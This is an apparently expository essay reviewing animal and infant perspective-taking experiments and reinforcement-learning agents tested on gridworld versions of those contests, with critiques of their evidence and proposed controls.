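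Hare and colleagues cautiously suggest that a chimpanzee may notice what its rival sees while food is being hidden and later act as if the rival were still looking at that scene. This would require some representation of what others see, but no concept of false belief.

### A failed replication and a reply

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to replicate the 2000 study in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. They argued that when there are two pieces of food, the food a subordinate ends up with is poor evidence of its reasoning, because the dominant takes the visible piece, leaving only the hidden one. The relevant measure is which piece the subordinate chooses before the dominant comes in.

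In their version of the barrier test, subordinates again ended up with more hidden than visible food, but they did not prefer to reach for the hidden piece first. Of 19 pairs, the subordinate reached more often for the hidden piece in four, for the visible piece in eight, and for neither in seven.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli proposed another explanation for any preference. Low-ranking chimpanzees have long experience of losing food in the open, so they may simply prefer to feed beside walls and other structures. To test this, the researchers turned the barrier sideways so that it hid nothing. Five of the six subordinates then favoured the food beside it, compared with four of six when the barrier hid the food. However, when the researchers repeated the experiment, they found no clear preference in any condition, and they concluded that their results supported neither explanation.

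A preference for structures can't explain the 2001 results, because the fruit in that study was always behind a bag. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli acknowledge this argument. In their own test with a single piece of food, subordinates took an average of 74 seconds to move it when a barrier hid it from the rival and 80 seconds when it lay in the open, which was not a reliable difference. But this test varied only what the rival could see at that moment, not what it had seen earlier.

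A later reply involving two members of the original team attributed the failure to the space in which the animals competed. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's arena measured 2.6 by 1.8 m, compared with 3 by 3 m in the original, and the pieces of food were closer together. In a cramped arena, a dominant can probably reach either piece almost at once, so a subordinate gains little by choosing the hidden one. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli had already pointed out that the original chimpanzees showed similar effects in another test with food only 50 cm apart, so the distance between the pieces may matter less than the size of the room. The team behind the reply then tested a new group of chimpanzees in a space that encouraged competition and found the original preference.

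The new result supports the reply. Together with the 2001 experiments, it makes it likely that chimpanzees can take into account what a rival can see, but do so only when the contest makes it worthwhile.

### A network in the subordinate's place

The contest is easy to set up as a reinforcement learning problem because the subordinate has one clear aim, to get food. In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) chose it for this reason and because many of the classic tests for people depend on language. They acknowledge that such contests are unnatural for humans, so there are no human results to compare with a network's.

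*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) recreates the food competition for artificial agents. The subordinate starts at the left edge of a gridworld, facing east. The dominant and one piece of food appear in random cells of a five-by-five area, with the dominant facing any of four directions. The subordinate gets +1000 for eating food that the dominant cannot see, −1000 for eating food that the dominant can see, and −0.1 for every step. An episode ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps, so a subordinate that never eats loses at most 10.

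The subordinate's policy is a *Q-network*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action in a given situation. It calculates

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′),

where V is the value of situation s, A is the advantage of action a, and the maximum is over all the actions available. The best action therefore has the value V, and every other action has less. The network is also recurrent, with a memory of 128 cells, because the subordinate faces the way it walks and can lose sight of the dominant or the food.

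The subordinate's input is a set of grids of ones and zeros. Separate grids mark the dominant's position, the food, and the cells the subordinate can currently see. Four more numbers encode which way the dominant faces. Labash and colleagues compared a map-like form of this input, in which positions and directions are fixed with north at the top, with a self-centred form that shifts and turns with the subordinate. They also compared map-like actions, such as "move north", with self-centred ones, such as "move forward", and trained the subordinate with each of the four combinations of input and action for 20 million steps.

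Only the policy with self-centred input and self-centred actions learned the task well. It took the food in 93.38% of the cases where it should and avoided it in 99.3% of the cases where it should not. The second figure is weaker evidence of learning, because a policy that never approached food would score 100% on it. The paper reports 78.49% and 95.89% for the policy with map-like input and actions, but later reports that the same policy took safe food 32.59% of the time, so one of these figures must belong to another combination of input and actions.

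Map-like input had worked better when the network didn't have to act. Labash and colleagues removed the network's memory and trained it on labelled examples to predict, from the starting scene, whether the dominant could see the food. With map-like input it was over 90% accurate after four passes through the data, while with self-centred input it reached only about 83% after twenty. Both accuracies are for scenes kept out of training. However, where the subordinate starts along the left edge doesn't affect whether the dominant can see the food. With map-like input, almost every held-out scene therefore matched a training scene in everything but the subordinate's own position. With self-centred input, a different starting position shifts the whole picture. This may account for part of the gap in accuracy.

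Labash and colleagues explain the reversal by how a decision is turned into movement. With a self-centred view and self-centred actions, the policy can just move forward if the food is ahead. If the view is self-centred but the actions are map-like, the policy also needs information about which way it is facing, which the view doesn't show. This explanation fits the mixed combinations better than the fully map-like one, where "move north" has the same effect whichever way the subordinate faces. The fully map-like combination may have failed because comparing two positions anywhere on a map was harder for such a small network to learn.

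### A lamp instead of a rival

The dominant in this experiment has no goal. It never goes for the food or punishes the subordinate, and the program calculates the food's value directly from the dominant's line of sight. There are no obstacles, and the dominant has a long range and a 180-degree field of vision, so it sees the half of the floor in front of it. If p is the dominant's cell, f is the food's cell and d is one step in the direction the dominant faces, then, leaving aside cells level with the dominant, it sees the food when

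d · (f − p) > 0.

For a dominant facing east, this means only that the food is further east than the dominant is.

A lamp that lights the half of the floor in front of it could replace the dominant rival without changing the network's inputs or rewards, if food were worth −1000 in the light and +1000 in the dark. The network would therefore learn the same thing about the lamp as it did about the rival.

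The network had to learn to combine the dominant's position and direction with the food's position, then remember the result while walking. But there are only 25 × 24 × 4, or 2,400, ways to place the dominant and the food and choose the dominant's direction. Training lasted at least 200,000 episodes, so each arrangement came up more than 80 times on average. The reported success rates come from these same arrangements, not from a held-out test.

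Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, write that explaining chimpanzees' success by behaviour rules feels ad hoc, because there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn those rules. We know that Labash and colleagues' network did have the experiences it needed. Psychologists call knowing *what* another can see "level 1" perspective taking and knowing *how* it looks to them "level 2". Labash and colleagues acknowledge the difference from chimpanzees by placing their network at "level 0", which they define as level 1 behaviour after extensive training.

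They also trained linear probes on each layer of the networks to predict whether the dominant could see the food. The probes succeeded for three of the four combinations of input and action, but only one combination had learned the task well, so at least two kinds of policy contained the information without making good use of it. The probes also can't show whether the information is about what the dominant sees or what the food is worth, because "the dominant sees the food" and "this food is worth −1000" are either both true or both false in every episode.

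### What the rival sees and what it wants

Working out what a rival can see and working out what it wants are different abilities. In the chimpanzee contests, the dominant nearly always wanted the fruit, and the experimenters varied what it had seen. A subordinate could therefore succeed by assuming that dominants come for any food they have seen, even if it could not represent a rival that wants something else. In Woodward's experiment, both toys were in plain view, and the infants had to work out which one the actor was after. They could do this without knowing that people sometimes fail to see things.

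Predicting whether a dominant rival will come for food usually requires knowing both what it has noticed and what it eats and can reach. Giving the rival a food preference, or putting a wall in its way, can therefore show whether a policy represents it as more than a dangerous area of floor.

This test can be run on the disc and the triangle, but not on the network trained by Labash and colleagues, because that network's input has no grid for walls and only one for food.

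1. Make the triangle compete. It walks to any food of its preferred colour that it has seen, by the shortest open route. The disc has to stand on the food for ten steps to eat it. It gains a point if it finishes and loses one if the triangle arrives first, so it should try only if it thinks the triangle is more likely to stay away than to come. The reward now depends on what the triangle does. The scripted rivals in Standoff, a gridworld described by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, already move and remember food in this way.
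2. On other floors, put a lamp in the triangle's place. It sometimes turns but never leaves its cell. The disc loses a point for eating in the light and gains one for eating in the dark.
3. Keep the other ingredients out of these contests. In training contests, the floor is open, the triangle likes the food, and it faces one way until it sets off. In the separate game where the disc waits on a mat for the triangle to cross, triangles walk around glass walls, stick to one colour, and return to squares after turning away from them.
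4. Freeze the weights. In each test, hold the triangle still until the disc is halfway to the food or has given up, record the choice, and end the round.

The table shows what the disc should do if it relies on each of four mechanisms.

| Scene | Avoids whatever is in front of the triangle | Represents seeing only | Represents goals only | Represents both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food in front of the triangle, open floor | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave |
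| Food behind the triangle, which never saw it | Take | Take | Leave | Take |
| Triangle saw the food, then turned away | Take | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Food in front, but sealed off from the triangle by glass | Leave | Leave | Take | Take |
| Food in front, of a colour the triangle ignores | Leave | Leave | Take | Take |

Labash and colleagues used the first two scenes, which can't separate the first mechanism from the second or the fourth. The third scene is a simple version of the 2001 experiments, in which nothing was visible to the dominant at the moment of choice. The last two scenes show whether the disc takes the triangle's goal and means into account. This training is unlikely to produce the pattern in the "goals only" column, since a disc that ignored what the triangle had seen would miss all the safe food behind it. That pattern would be much more likely in a disc trained among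 triangles that always saw the whole floor.

As a matched control, the experimenter repeats every scene with a lamp in the triangle's cell, pointing the same way and turning when the triangle turned. Light passes through glass and falls on every colour, so the right choices for the lamp are those in the first column. A disc that makes those choices for both the lamp and the triangle has learned to avoid a lit area. If it makes them for the lamp but makes the choices in the last column for the triangle, it treats the triangle as something that sees food and goes after it.

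The glass condition needs its own control, because the disc might have learned that food near glass is safe. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's sideways barrier suggests leaving a gap in the glass that the triangle can reach in two steps. A disc with a goal model should then leave the food alone again. To test the role of colour, the experimenter can keep the food the same and use a triangle that collects green in half of the trials and one that collects yellow in the other half.

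The glass also solves the problem with the probes. Food behind it is visible to the triangle but safe for the disc, whereas in the original experiment food was dangerous exactly when the triangle could see it. The experimenter can train a probe on ordinary contests to predict whether the triangle sees the food, then apply it unchanged to the scenes with glass. If the probe still predicts that the triangle sees the food while the disc walks over and eats it, the activations represent what the triangle sees separately from whether the food is dangerous.

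## Separating learned rules from inference

Each control in the feeding contests rules out one learned rule, but a sceptic can always propose a more complex one. Researchers have tried two ways to address this. One is to vary the contest so much that the subject meets most combinations of events for the first time, so learning a separate rule for each combination would not help. The other is to let the subject learn how an unfamiliar screen affects its own view, then test whether it expects the screen to affect a rival's view in the same way.

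### Contests the subject has never met

The feeding contest that Penn and Povinelli proposed in 2007 has three stages. In stage 1, the subject is alone with a large and a small piece of food and learns to take the large one. In stage 2, a dominant rival that has seen everything always goes for the large piece, so the subject learns to settle for the small one. Stage 3 consists of at least eight variations, which differ only in when the experimenters place, move or remove food and when they block the rival's view. For example, if the rival sees them put out only the small piece, it will head for that piece, so the subject should take the large one, even though doing so has never worked with a rival present.

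*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) turns this design into a set of gridworld trials. Five boxes stand between a player and a rival, and the rival is closer to them, so it wins any race to the same box. A large and a small treat go into two of the boxes, and the rival sees both placements, one or neither. Up to two swaps move treats between boxes, and the rival may see any number of them. Combining the three placement conditions with the six swap conditions gives 18 basic types of trial. Varying which treat comes first, which one moves and where it goes produces 296 orders of events. Varying the timing, the boxes used and whether the rival is present brings the total to 47,040 trials.

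In one difficult trial, a wall blocks the rival's view while the large treat goes into box 2. The wall disappears, and the rival sees the small treat go into box 4. Then the wall returns and the two treats change places. The rival knows only about the small treat and falsely believes it is still in box 4. The rival will therefore go to box 4, where the large treat now is, and the player should take the small treat from box 2. A player with the rule "take the large treat if the rival never saw it" would go to box 4 and get nothing.

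Michelson and colleagues trained small image-processing networks with a memory to choose the right box. The networks scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial they had trained on, but this doesn't show that they worked out what the rival believed. Training used 1.28 million examples, enough to show each of the 47,040 trials about 27 times, and Michelson and colleagues acknowledge that a network could succeed by memorising rules for particular situations.

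They then trained networks on every trial without a rival, plus only one kind of trial with a rival. One network's training matched stages 1 and 2, because its rival was always fully informed. What it learned did not carry over to uninformed or misinformed rivals. In general, networks did almost perfectly on new kinds of trial if the correct treat was the same size as in training, and badly otherwise. Transfer was hardest to the kind of trial in the example, where the rival has never seen the large treat and is wrong about the small one. In 34.5% of those trials, the rival ends up at the large treat by accident, so a network that always took the large treat would be right only 65.5% of the time.

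Michelson and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to learn "shallow mechanical patterns". This seems right, but the training for stages 1 and 2 did not require the network to learn anything else. The rule "small treat if there is a rival, large treat if there isn't" is correct on all of those trials. A wall sometimes hid events from the rival, but the rival always ended up with true beliefs about both treats, so the network could ignore the wall. A chimpanzee reaches stage 3 after years of watching others miss things. A network also needs some experience with ignorant rivals before we can learn much from its failure with a new kind of ignorance.

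### Which parts of the reasoning generalise

Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025), in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, provided some of that experience. They divided the trials into four sets:

- trials without a rival
- trials with a fully informed rival
- simple trials, in which the rival sees no swaps and either knows only about the small treat or knows about neither
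- complex trials, which include every rival with a false belief

Michelson and colleagues also wrote a program that solves the contest with explicit rules. Some parts find the treats at each step and detect whether anything blocks the view. Others combine this information into a belief about where the treats are and choose a box. One set of parts does this for the player and another for the rival, and the player's final choice takes the rival's predicted choice into account. The program gets every trial right. The researchers then replaced one part at a time with a small neural network and trained it using only the correct final box, while the other parts kept their rules.

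The part that finds treats for the player generalised almost perfectly, even after training without a rival. The parts that handle the rival's view of the treats and its beliefs generalised to the complex trials once training included the simple ones. The part that detects whether the rival can see did worst. Without complex trials in its training, it scored 40% to 52% on them, compared with 20% for guessing. Yet its task was one of the easiest, because it only had to report whether a wall blocked the rival's view at each of five steps. The problem is probably the feedback, because many patterns of seeing and not seeing lead the rival to the same box, so the correct final answer gives little information about what the rival saw at each step.

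Some of the player's own parts generalise well, so the parts for the rival might generalise better if they used the same weights. This resembles *simulation theory*, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in the others' place and using their own minds as a model. Michelson and colleagues tried several forms of weight sharing, but none consistently improved generalisation.

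One reason is that the player sees everything. It never misses a swap and ends up wrong about where a treat is, so it never experiences what it needs to predict in a misinformed rival. Michelson and colleagues tried to provide this experience by randomly blanking out the player's view, eventually at half of the steps. This helped the shared parts that find treats, but it didn't consistently help the others. A network might learn from random blanks how missing an event affects its beliefs, but because the blanks have no visible cause, it can't learn from them that walls make others miss events.

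### What reinforcement learning would add

All of these networks learned by supervised learning, from five pictures of the scene taken by a player that stood still and a label giving the right box for every trial. A reinforcement learning policy would receive only the reward for its own choice. If it still did well on held-out kinds of false belief, that would show that reward alone can lead a network to track what a rival has seen. The policy would also have to move and remember events for itself. It could play as the rival in some games and miss swaps because a real wall blocked its view. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025) lists such role reversal among its ways of exposing a player to uncertainty.

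A failure would be harder to interpret in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. After stage 2, a policy that always takes the small treat has little reason to try another box, so it may never discover that an ignorant rival leaves the large one alone. Michelson and colleagues designed the gridworld to work with standard reinforcement-learning software, and their advice on rewards helps with this problem. With five boxes, they recommend making the large treat worth more than five times as much as the small one, because otherwise always taking the small treat could become a good strategy. They also recommend a small penalty for empty boxes to discourage guessing. If the large treat is worth 6, the small one 1 and an empty box −1, a random choice without a rival earns 0.8 on average, less than a certain small treat.

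The rival in these trials, as in the chimpanzee contests, always wants the best treat it knows of, so the trials don't test whether a player can tell what a rival wants. The gridworld can also include rivals that prefer small treats or search for empty boxes, and their colour shows which kind they are. In the example above, a rival looking for an empty box would avoid box 4, because it believes the small treat is there. The player should then take the large treat from box 4 after the same sequence of events.

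An ordinary rival that has seen at least one treat goes to where it last saw the best treat it knows of. This short rule covers every trial with such a rival, however many the experimenter adds, and a policy that succeeded on every held-out kind of trial might have learned it. The rule includes an outcome, so it is more than a behaviour rule. But applying it requires the learner to tell when a rival sees something, which the learner may do with a list of familiar cues, such as walls and turned heads.

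### Trying on the blindfold

To test this, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed giving an animal two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour. By wearing them, the animal learns that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs, with only its own experience to indicate whether that person can see. The experiment by Povinelli and Vonk with red and blue buckets uses the same idea.

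Infants of 18 months pass a version of this test. In an experiment by Meltzoff and Brooks, some infants wore ordinary blindfolds and others wore trick ones that looked opaque but let them see. Infants who had worn the trick kind were more likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze to a toy. Senju and colleagues combined the blindfolds with a false-belief test, in which an actor watched someone hide an object, then wore a blindfold while the object was taken away. Infants who had worn an ordinary blindfold looked where the object had been, as if they expected the actor to search there, but those who had worn a trick one did not.

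Ravens offer a test closer to real competition, because they hide food and steal each other's hoards. Earlier work on a related bird, the western scrub-jay, had shown how hard such behaviour is to interpret. Scrub-jays often move their food if another bird watched them hide it, and those that have stolen food are more likely to do so. Michelson and colleagues point out that a jay could do this just by remembering that a rival's head had been turned towards the hiding place. A computer model by Van der Vaart and colleagues explains this behaviour as a result of stress, without any mindreading.

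Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, designed a test in which ravens could not see a rival's head. A wall with windows separated two rooms. When the windows were open and another raven could watch, ravens finished hiding their food sooner and returned less often to improve the hiding places. When the windows were covered, they took longer, although they could still hear the other raven. The researchers then taught each bird to look through a peephole in a cover and find food that a person had hidden in the next room. In the test, the covers were closed, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker in the empty next room played raven sounds.

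The nine ravens behaved much as if a rival were watching. They hid their food faster than they had with everything closed (p = 0.012) and returned less often to improve the hiding places (p = 0.024). The stress model instead predicts that watched birds hide more food and return more often. These ravens had never seen another raven use a peephole, so they could not have learned how ravens behave behind one.

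The experiment did not test a group of ravens with the peephole blocked, so the birds may have been reacting to an open hole that had frightened them at first. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that the ravens still went back to look at their hiding places and avoided only touching them, which could give the location away. This makes general fear unlikely. But the ravens as a group did not hide their food on the side of the room hidden from the open peephole, so they did not seem to work out what a rival could see from there.

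### Apes, King Kong and a white screen

Tests with apes go further and try to detect whether the apes expect someone to act on a false belief. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed apes films in which a man pursues a character dressed as King Kong or a stone that King Kong has stolen. King Kong or the stone is hidden in one of two places, moves to the other, then leaves the scene. The man returns and walks or reaches midway between the two places, while an eye tracker records where the ape looks first.

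There were two versions of the film. In both, the man saw the first hiding and missed the final removal. In one version, called FB1, he also saw the move in between, while in FB2 he missed it. Used together, the two versions exclude some simple rules about where he will search:

| Rule | FB1 | FB2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first hiding place | First | First |
| The last place the target was hidden | Second | Second |
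| Where the man last saw the target | Second | First |

In the experiment where King Kong himself hid, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either place looked first where the man should have believed him to be (p = 0.098). In the experiment with the stone, 17 of 22 did so (p = 0.016). The combined result for the 29 apes in both experiments was stronger (p = 0.001). Apes had failed earlier false-belief tests that required them to choose food, but *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann et al., 2017) reports success in a task where they had to act. The evidence therefore does not come only from eye movements.

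Krupenye and colleagues accept that the apes could have used the rule in the last row of the table. Heyes offered an even simpler explanation, *submentalising*, in which general processes of attention and memory produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. For example, the man's movements might distract an ape from the moving object, so that the ape itself still imagines the object in its old place. This is unlikely, because eye tracking showed that the apes watched the object's movements closely.

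Heyes also suggested repeating the test with something inanimate instead of the man. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) did so in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*. The apes looked ahead much less often and showed no significant tendency to look at the correct place. This is only modest evidence against submentalising, because apes that rarely look ahead show little about where they would have looked.

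A bigger problem is that the original test has not replicated reliably with people. In a 2019 summary of the attempts, Kano and colleagues wrote that FB1 had mostly replicated but FB2 had not. In some studies, people in FB2 looked at the wrong place more often than chance, perhaps because they were simply looking at the object's last location, which is the correct answer in FB1. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* describes a control condition in which the actor sees everything and so has no false belief. This condition also gave some evidence that people simply tracked the object. The original patterns largely failed to replicate in these studies, even in FB1. *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?* criticises the original studies for having no such control and for giving each participant only one test trial.

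Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, used FB2 for this reason and combined it with Heyes's idea. They showed apes a white screen decorated with tinsel. The screen was opaque for 23 apes, and for the other 24 it was layered mesh that they could see through from close up. The two kinds looked identical from a distance. The next day, every ape watched the same film, in which the man hid behind such a screen while King Kong moved the object and then took it away.

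Thirty of the 47 apes looked at either box while the man reached between them. Kano and colleagues scored each ape as (T − D)/(T + D), where T is the time spent looking at the box where the man last saw the object and D is the time spent on the other box. Apes that had experienced the screen as opaque scored higher than those that could see through it (p = 0.033). The opaque group's scores were also above zero, while the other group's were not reliably different from zero. Excluding the apes that had seen FB2 in 2016, the opaque group averaged 0.52, which means they spent 76% of their looking time on the box where the man last saw the object. The groups did not differ in where they looked first (p = 0.46).

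The two groups watched identical films, so no rule about what the man did in them can explain the difference. Attention probably doesn't explain it either, because both groups watched the screen and the moving object equally closely. But the result is fairly weak, because it appeared in only one of the two measures and Kano and colleagues changed the design after they had started. One chimpanzee was afraid of an earlier black screen, and the see-through version was hard to see through. They also describe a longer rule that would still explain the result, which is that the apes may have learned that the screen blocks lines of sight and expected the man to search where he last had a clear view of the object.

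This ability doesn't appear in every animal that is good at reading human behaviour. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, tested 92 pet dogs with a blue tunnel and a yellow one. One contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. In the first experiment, 23 of 32 dogs went straight to the transparent screen when they wanted to see what a person was doing, so they had learned which was which. But they followed the person's gaze through both tunnels equally. In the second, 60 other dogs could steal forbidden food, but they did not prefer the piece that an opaque screen hid from the person. Without the test of what the dogs remembered, their failure could have meant only that they had forgotten which screen was which. Chimpanzees in an earlier study also ignored such differences when following gaze, but used them when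 stealing food.

### A screen for the disc

A policy can take the same test. Michelson and colleagues considered goggles beyond the scope of their gridworld, because the test requires a first-person view and memory that lasts across sessions. Putting the experience and the contest in the same game means the disc needs memory only within that game. Screens look solid from a distance, so the disc has to stand right behind one to find out whether it can see through it, and remember the result until the end of the game. The clear colours are chosen at random for each game, so the network can't store the answer in its weights.

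Training would use two sets of games. In one, the disc is alone and can look through screens, glass and grey walls to see where food goes before fetching it. In the other, it competes with the triangle. Food starts in one box and moves to another while either glass or a grey wall stands in front of the triangle. The triangle then goes to the box where it last saw the food. The disc gains a point if it goes to the new box and the triangle goes to the old one, loses a point if both go to the new box, and scores nothing if the disc stays away. It should therefore go only if it thinks the triangle probably missed the move. In some of these games, a crate replaces the triangle and slides to the new box three times in four, whatever stands in front of it, so the disc should leave the food alone.

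The experimenter then freezes the weights. At the start of each test game, the disc spends a few steps behind a purple screen. Then a purple screen stands in front of the triangle while the food moves. After that, the disc receives the same images whether purple screens are clear or opaque in that game, so only its memory can change its behavior. If it applies its own experience to the triangle, it should go for the food when the screen is opaque and stay away when it is clear. If it has learned that anything solid-looking blocks the triangle's view, it will go for the food in both cases. If an opaque screen merely makes it bolder, it will also go for the food when the crate is there. Separate games should check that the disc remembers how purple screens affect its own view, as Lonardo and colleagues did with their dogs.

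Training must never show another actor behind a coloured screen. Even watching a triangle go to the wrong box from behind such a screen could teach the disc what to expect. As in the junction test, the game should end before the triangle moves. Clear screens helped the disc find food when it was alone, so if it had only learned to associate them with reward, it would be bolder after a clear screen, which is the wrong response.

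The disc might fail because glass and grey walls are too few examples for it to learn that what blocks its own view also blocks the triangle's. The experimenter should also train networks with many familiar barriers, such as hedges, nets and fences, before concluding that networks of this kind can't make the connection.

Shared weights make a successful result harder to interpret. Developers often train one network to control every player in a game. If that network also controlled the triangle in contests with coloured screens, it would sometimes have stood behind an opaque one, missed the move and gone to the wrong box. The lost reward would have changed the weights, which the disc also uses. The network could then have learned what triangles do behind opaque screens, although the disc had never competed against one there. An experimenter who uses shared weights therefore has to keep coloured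 screens out of the contests for both roles.

It is still worth comparing networks that share weights with networks that have separate weights, trained under the same restrictions. If only the networks with shared weights pass, playing both roles probably helped the disc apply its own experience to the triangle. If the networks with separate weights also pass, the disc can do so without ever having controlled a triangle.

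## Reading a partner's target from a network's activations

A behavioural test can reveal what the disc expects of the triangle only if the disc acts on that expectation. A probe might find the expectation in the network's activations before the disc moves. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues tried this in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), using policies that had learned to cooperate from reward alone. They gave fuller results in a journal version with the same title (2022).

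### Three agents and three landmarks

The task takes place on a flat surface where three agents can move in any direction. They have to cover three landmarks, and nobody tells them which agent should take which. The reward at each step is

r = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) − c,

where d₁ is the distance from landmark 1 to whichever agent is closest to it, d₂ and d₃ are the same for the other landmarks, and c is the number of collisions. If the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and there is one collision, the reward is −1.8. The agents do best when they spread out, with one on each landmark.

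Each agent's network receives 14 numbers: the agent's own position and velocity, and the positions of the three landmarks and the two other agents relative to it. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units each and no memory, so it chooses every move from its current inputs alone.

Matiisen and colleagues trained the networks for 100,000 games, froze them and recorded 4,000 more games of 25 steps each. For each step, they fitted a separate linear probe to predict, from one agent's activations, which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the game. They tested the probes on games they had not used for fitting, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

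Probes on the first hidden layer were right 55% to 80% of the time, and their accuracy rose as the game went on. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on the 14 input numbers or on the network's chosen action stayed close to chance. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the first layer transforms the input in a way that makes the partners' targets easier to read. They suggest that the second layer has more to do with choosing an action and loses some of this information.

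### What the probes may have picked up

The probes beat chance even at the first step, when no agent has done anything that could reveal its target. Matiisen and colleagues suggest this could come from assuming that each agent goes to the closest landmark. That assumption would also become more accurate during the game, because agents get closer to the landmarks they end up covering. The rise in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network gradually infers its partners' targets.

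A nearest-landmark rule falls well short of a goal model, because it ignores the route and gives the same answer for every partner in the same position. The task has no walls and all the agents have the same goal, so it can't show which of the two a network has learned.

The networks can't be using a motion model of their partners either. They have no memory, and their input includes their own velocity but not their partners', so they can't tell whether a partner is approaching a landmark or moving away from it. This removes a common confound, but it also means that the networks get no information from a partner's behaviour during the game beyond the partner's current position.

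Chance may also be too low a baseline. The probes predicted an agent's own final landmark better than its partners'. When the three agents end up on different landmarks, a probe that detected only the agent's own target could exclude that landmark and pick one of the other two at random, which would be right about each partner half the time. An accuracy of 55% is barely above that, although 80% is well above it.

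The comparison with the raw input has a similar weakness, because a linear probe can't calculate distances. Suppose a partner is at position p on a line and a landmark is at position l. The distance between them is |p − l|, and it stays the same if we reflect the whole scene, whereas any weighted sum of p and l changes sign. But the hidden units in these networks output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and

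|p − l| = max(0, p − l) + max(0, l − p).

A linear probe can read the distance exactly from just two such units. A layer of 128 units with random weights would contain many rough versions of them, so a probe might do much better on an untrained network than on the raw input. Matiisen and colleagues don't report a probe on an untrained network, so how much of the improvement came from training is unclear.

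### Partners that always go to the same spot

Matiisen and colleagues also tested whether the agents could adapt to unfamiliar partners. They replaced two of the three agents with scripted "Sheldon" agents, each of which went straight to a fixed landmark. The trained agent only had to go to the remaining landmark.

The table shows percentages from one training run. The left columns show how often each agent covered each landmark when it played with its training partners, counting only the 48% of games in which the team covered all three landmarks. The right columns show how often the team succeeded when two scripted partners left only the given landmark free.

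| | Covered 1 | Covered 2 | Covered 3 | Only 1 free | Only 2 free | Only 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74 | 25 | 1 | 65 | 42 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 28 | 75 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 5 | 2 | 78 |

The agents had largely solved the task by convention. Each landmark always occupies the same place in the list of inputs, wherever it is on the surface, so agent 3 could learn to go to landmark 3 and leave the others to its partners, with little need to model them. When agent 3 was teamed with scripted partners, the team almost always failed if one of them took agent 3's usual landmark. If they left it free, the team did better than the 48% it achieved with three trained agents, because scripted partners are very reliable.

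The right-hand columns also indicate how much each agent took its partners into account. An agent that ignored them would end up at the same landmark whichever one was free, so its three success rates could not add up to more than 100%, except for rare games in which two landmarks are close enough to cover at once. The totals are 110% for agent 1, 105% for agent 2 and 85% for agent 3, which are consistent with agents that almost entirely ignored their partners.

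Matiisen and colleagues tried three fixes. *Shuffling* changes the order of the agents in every game, so a network can't rely on the partner in a given place in its input always behaving the same way. *Sharing* uses one network for all three agents. An *ensemble* trains several networks for each position, which gives every agent more varied partners. The table shows the percentage of games in which the team covered all three landmarks, averaged over five training runs.

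| Training | With training partners | With scripted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 | 31.0 |
| Shared | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Shuffled | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| Ensemble | 60.8 | 29.5 |

An agent that ignores its partners can average at most about 33% in the right-hand column. The original and ensemble agents score below this limit, and the shuffled agents score somewhat above it. The ensemble's networks still developed favourite landmarks, although using an ensemble had seemed a natural way to prevent this.

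The main probe results and the worst failures come from different networks, so together they don't show that the agents failed to use information the probes found. In the original networks, a probe could predict agent 3's target almost perfectly by always answering "landmark 3". Matiisen and colleagues therefore reported their main probe results for the shuffled networks, which performed about as well with scripted partners as with familiar ones. These networks seem to respond to their partners, perhaps through a rule such as "avoid a landmark that another agent is near". Matiisen and colleagues point out in the journal version that an agent only has to work out whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner is going where.

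### A readable target that barely affects behaviour

Cao's 2026 personal blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, followed a probe with an intervention. Two agents started at the bottom of a gridworld nine cells wide and seven high, with three corridors leading up to three goals. Each agent knew only its own goal, and they lost reward if they collided. Their network had a memory laid out like the grid, with 32 numbers for each cell.

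Cao trained probes to predict from agent A's memory which corridor agent B was heading for. Their macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each corridor and averages the results, rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by the fifth step. The world is so small that B could be in its corridor or right in front of it by then. Much of the rise may simply reflect B's position, and Cao doesn't report a probe on the raw picture, which would help test this.

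Cao then took the direction in activation space that the probe associated with a corridor and added it to A's memory during a game. If A relied on this direction to predict B, it should have acted as though B were heading for that corridor. A's action probabilities shifted slightly, but its behavior stayed much the same. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random direction, 1.35 times as large.

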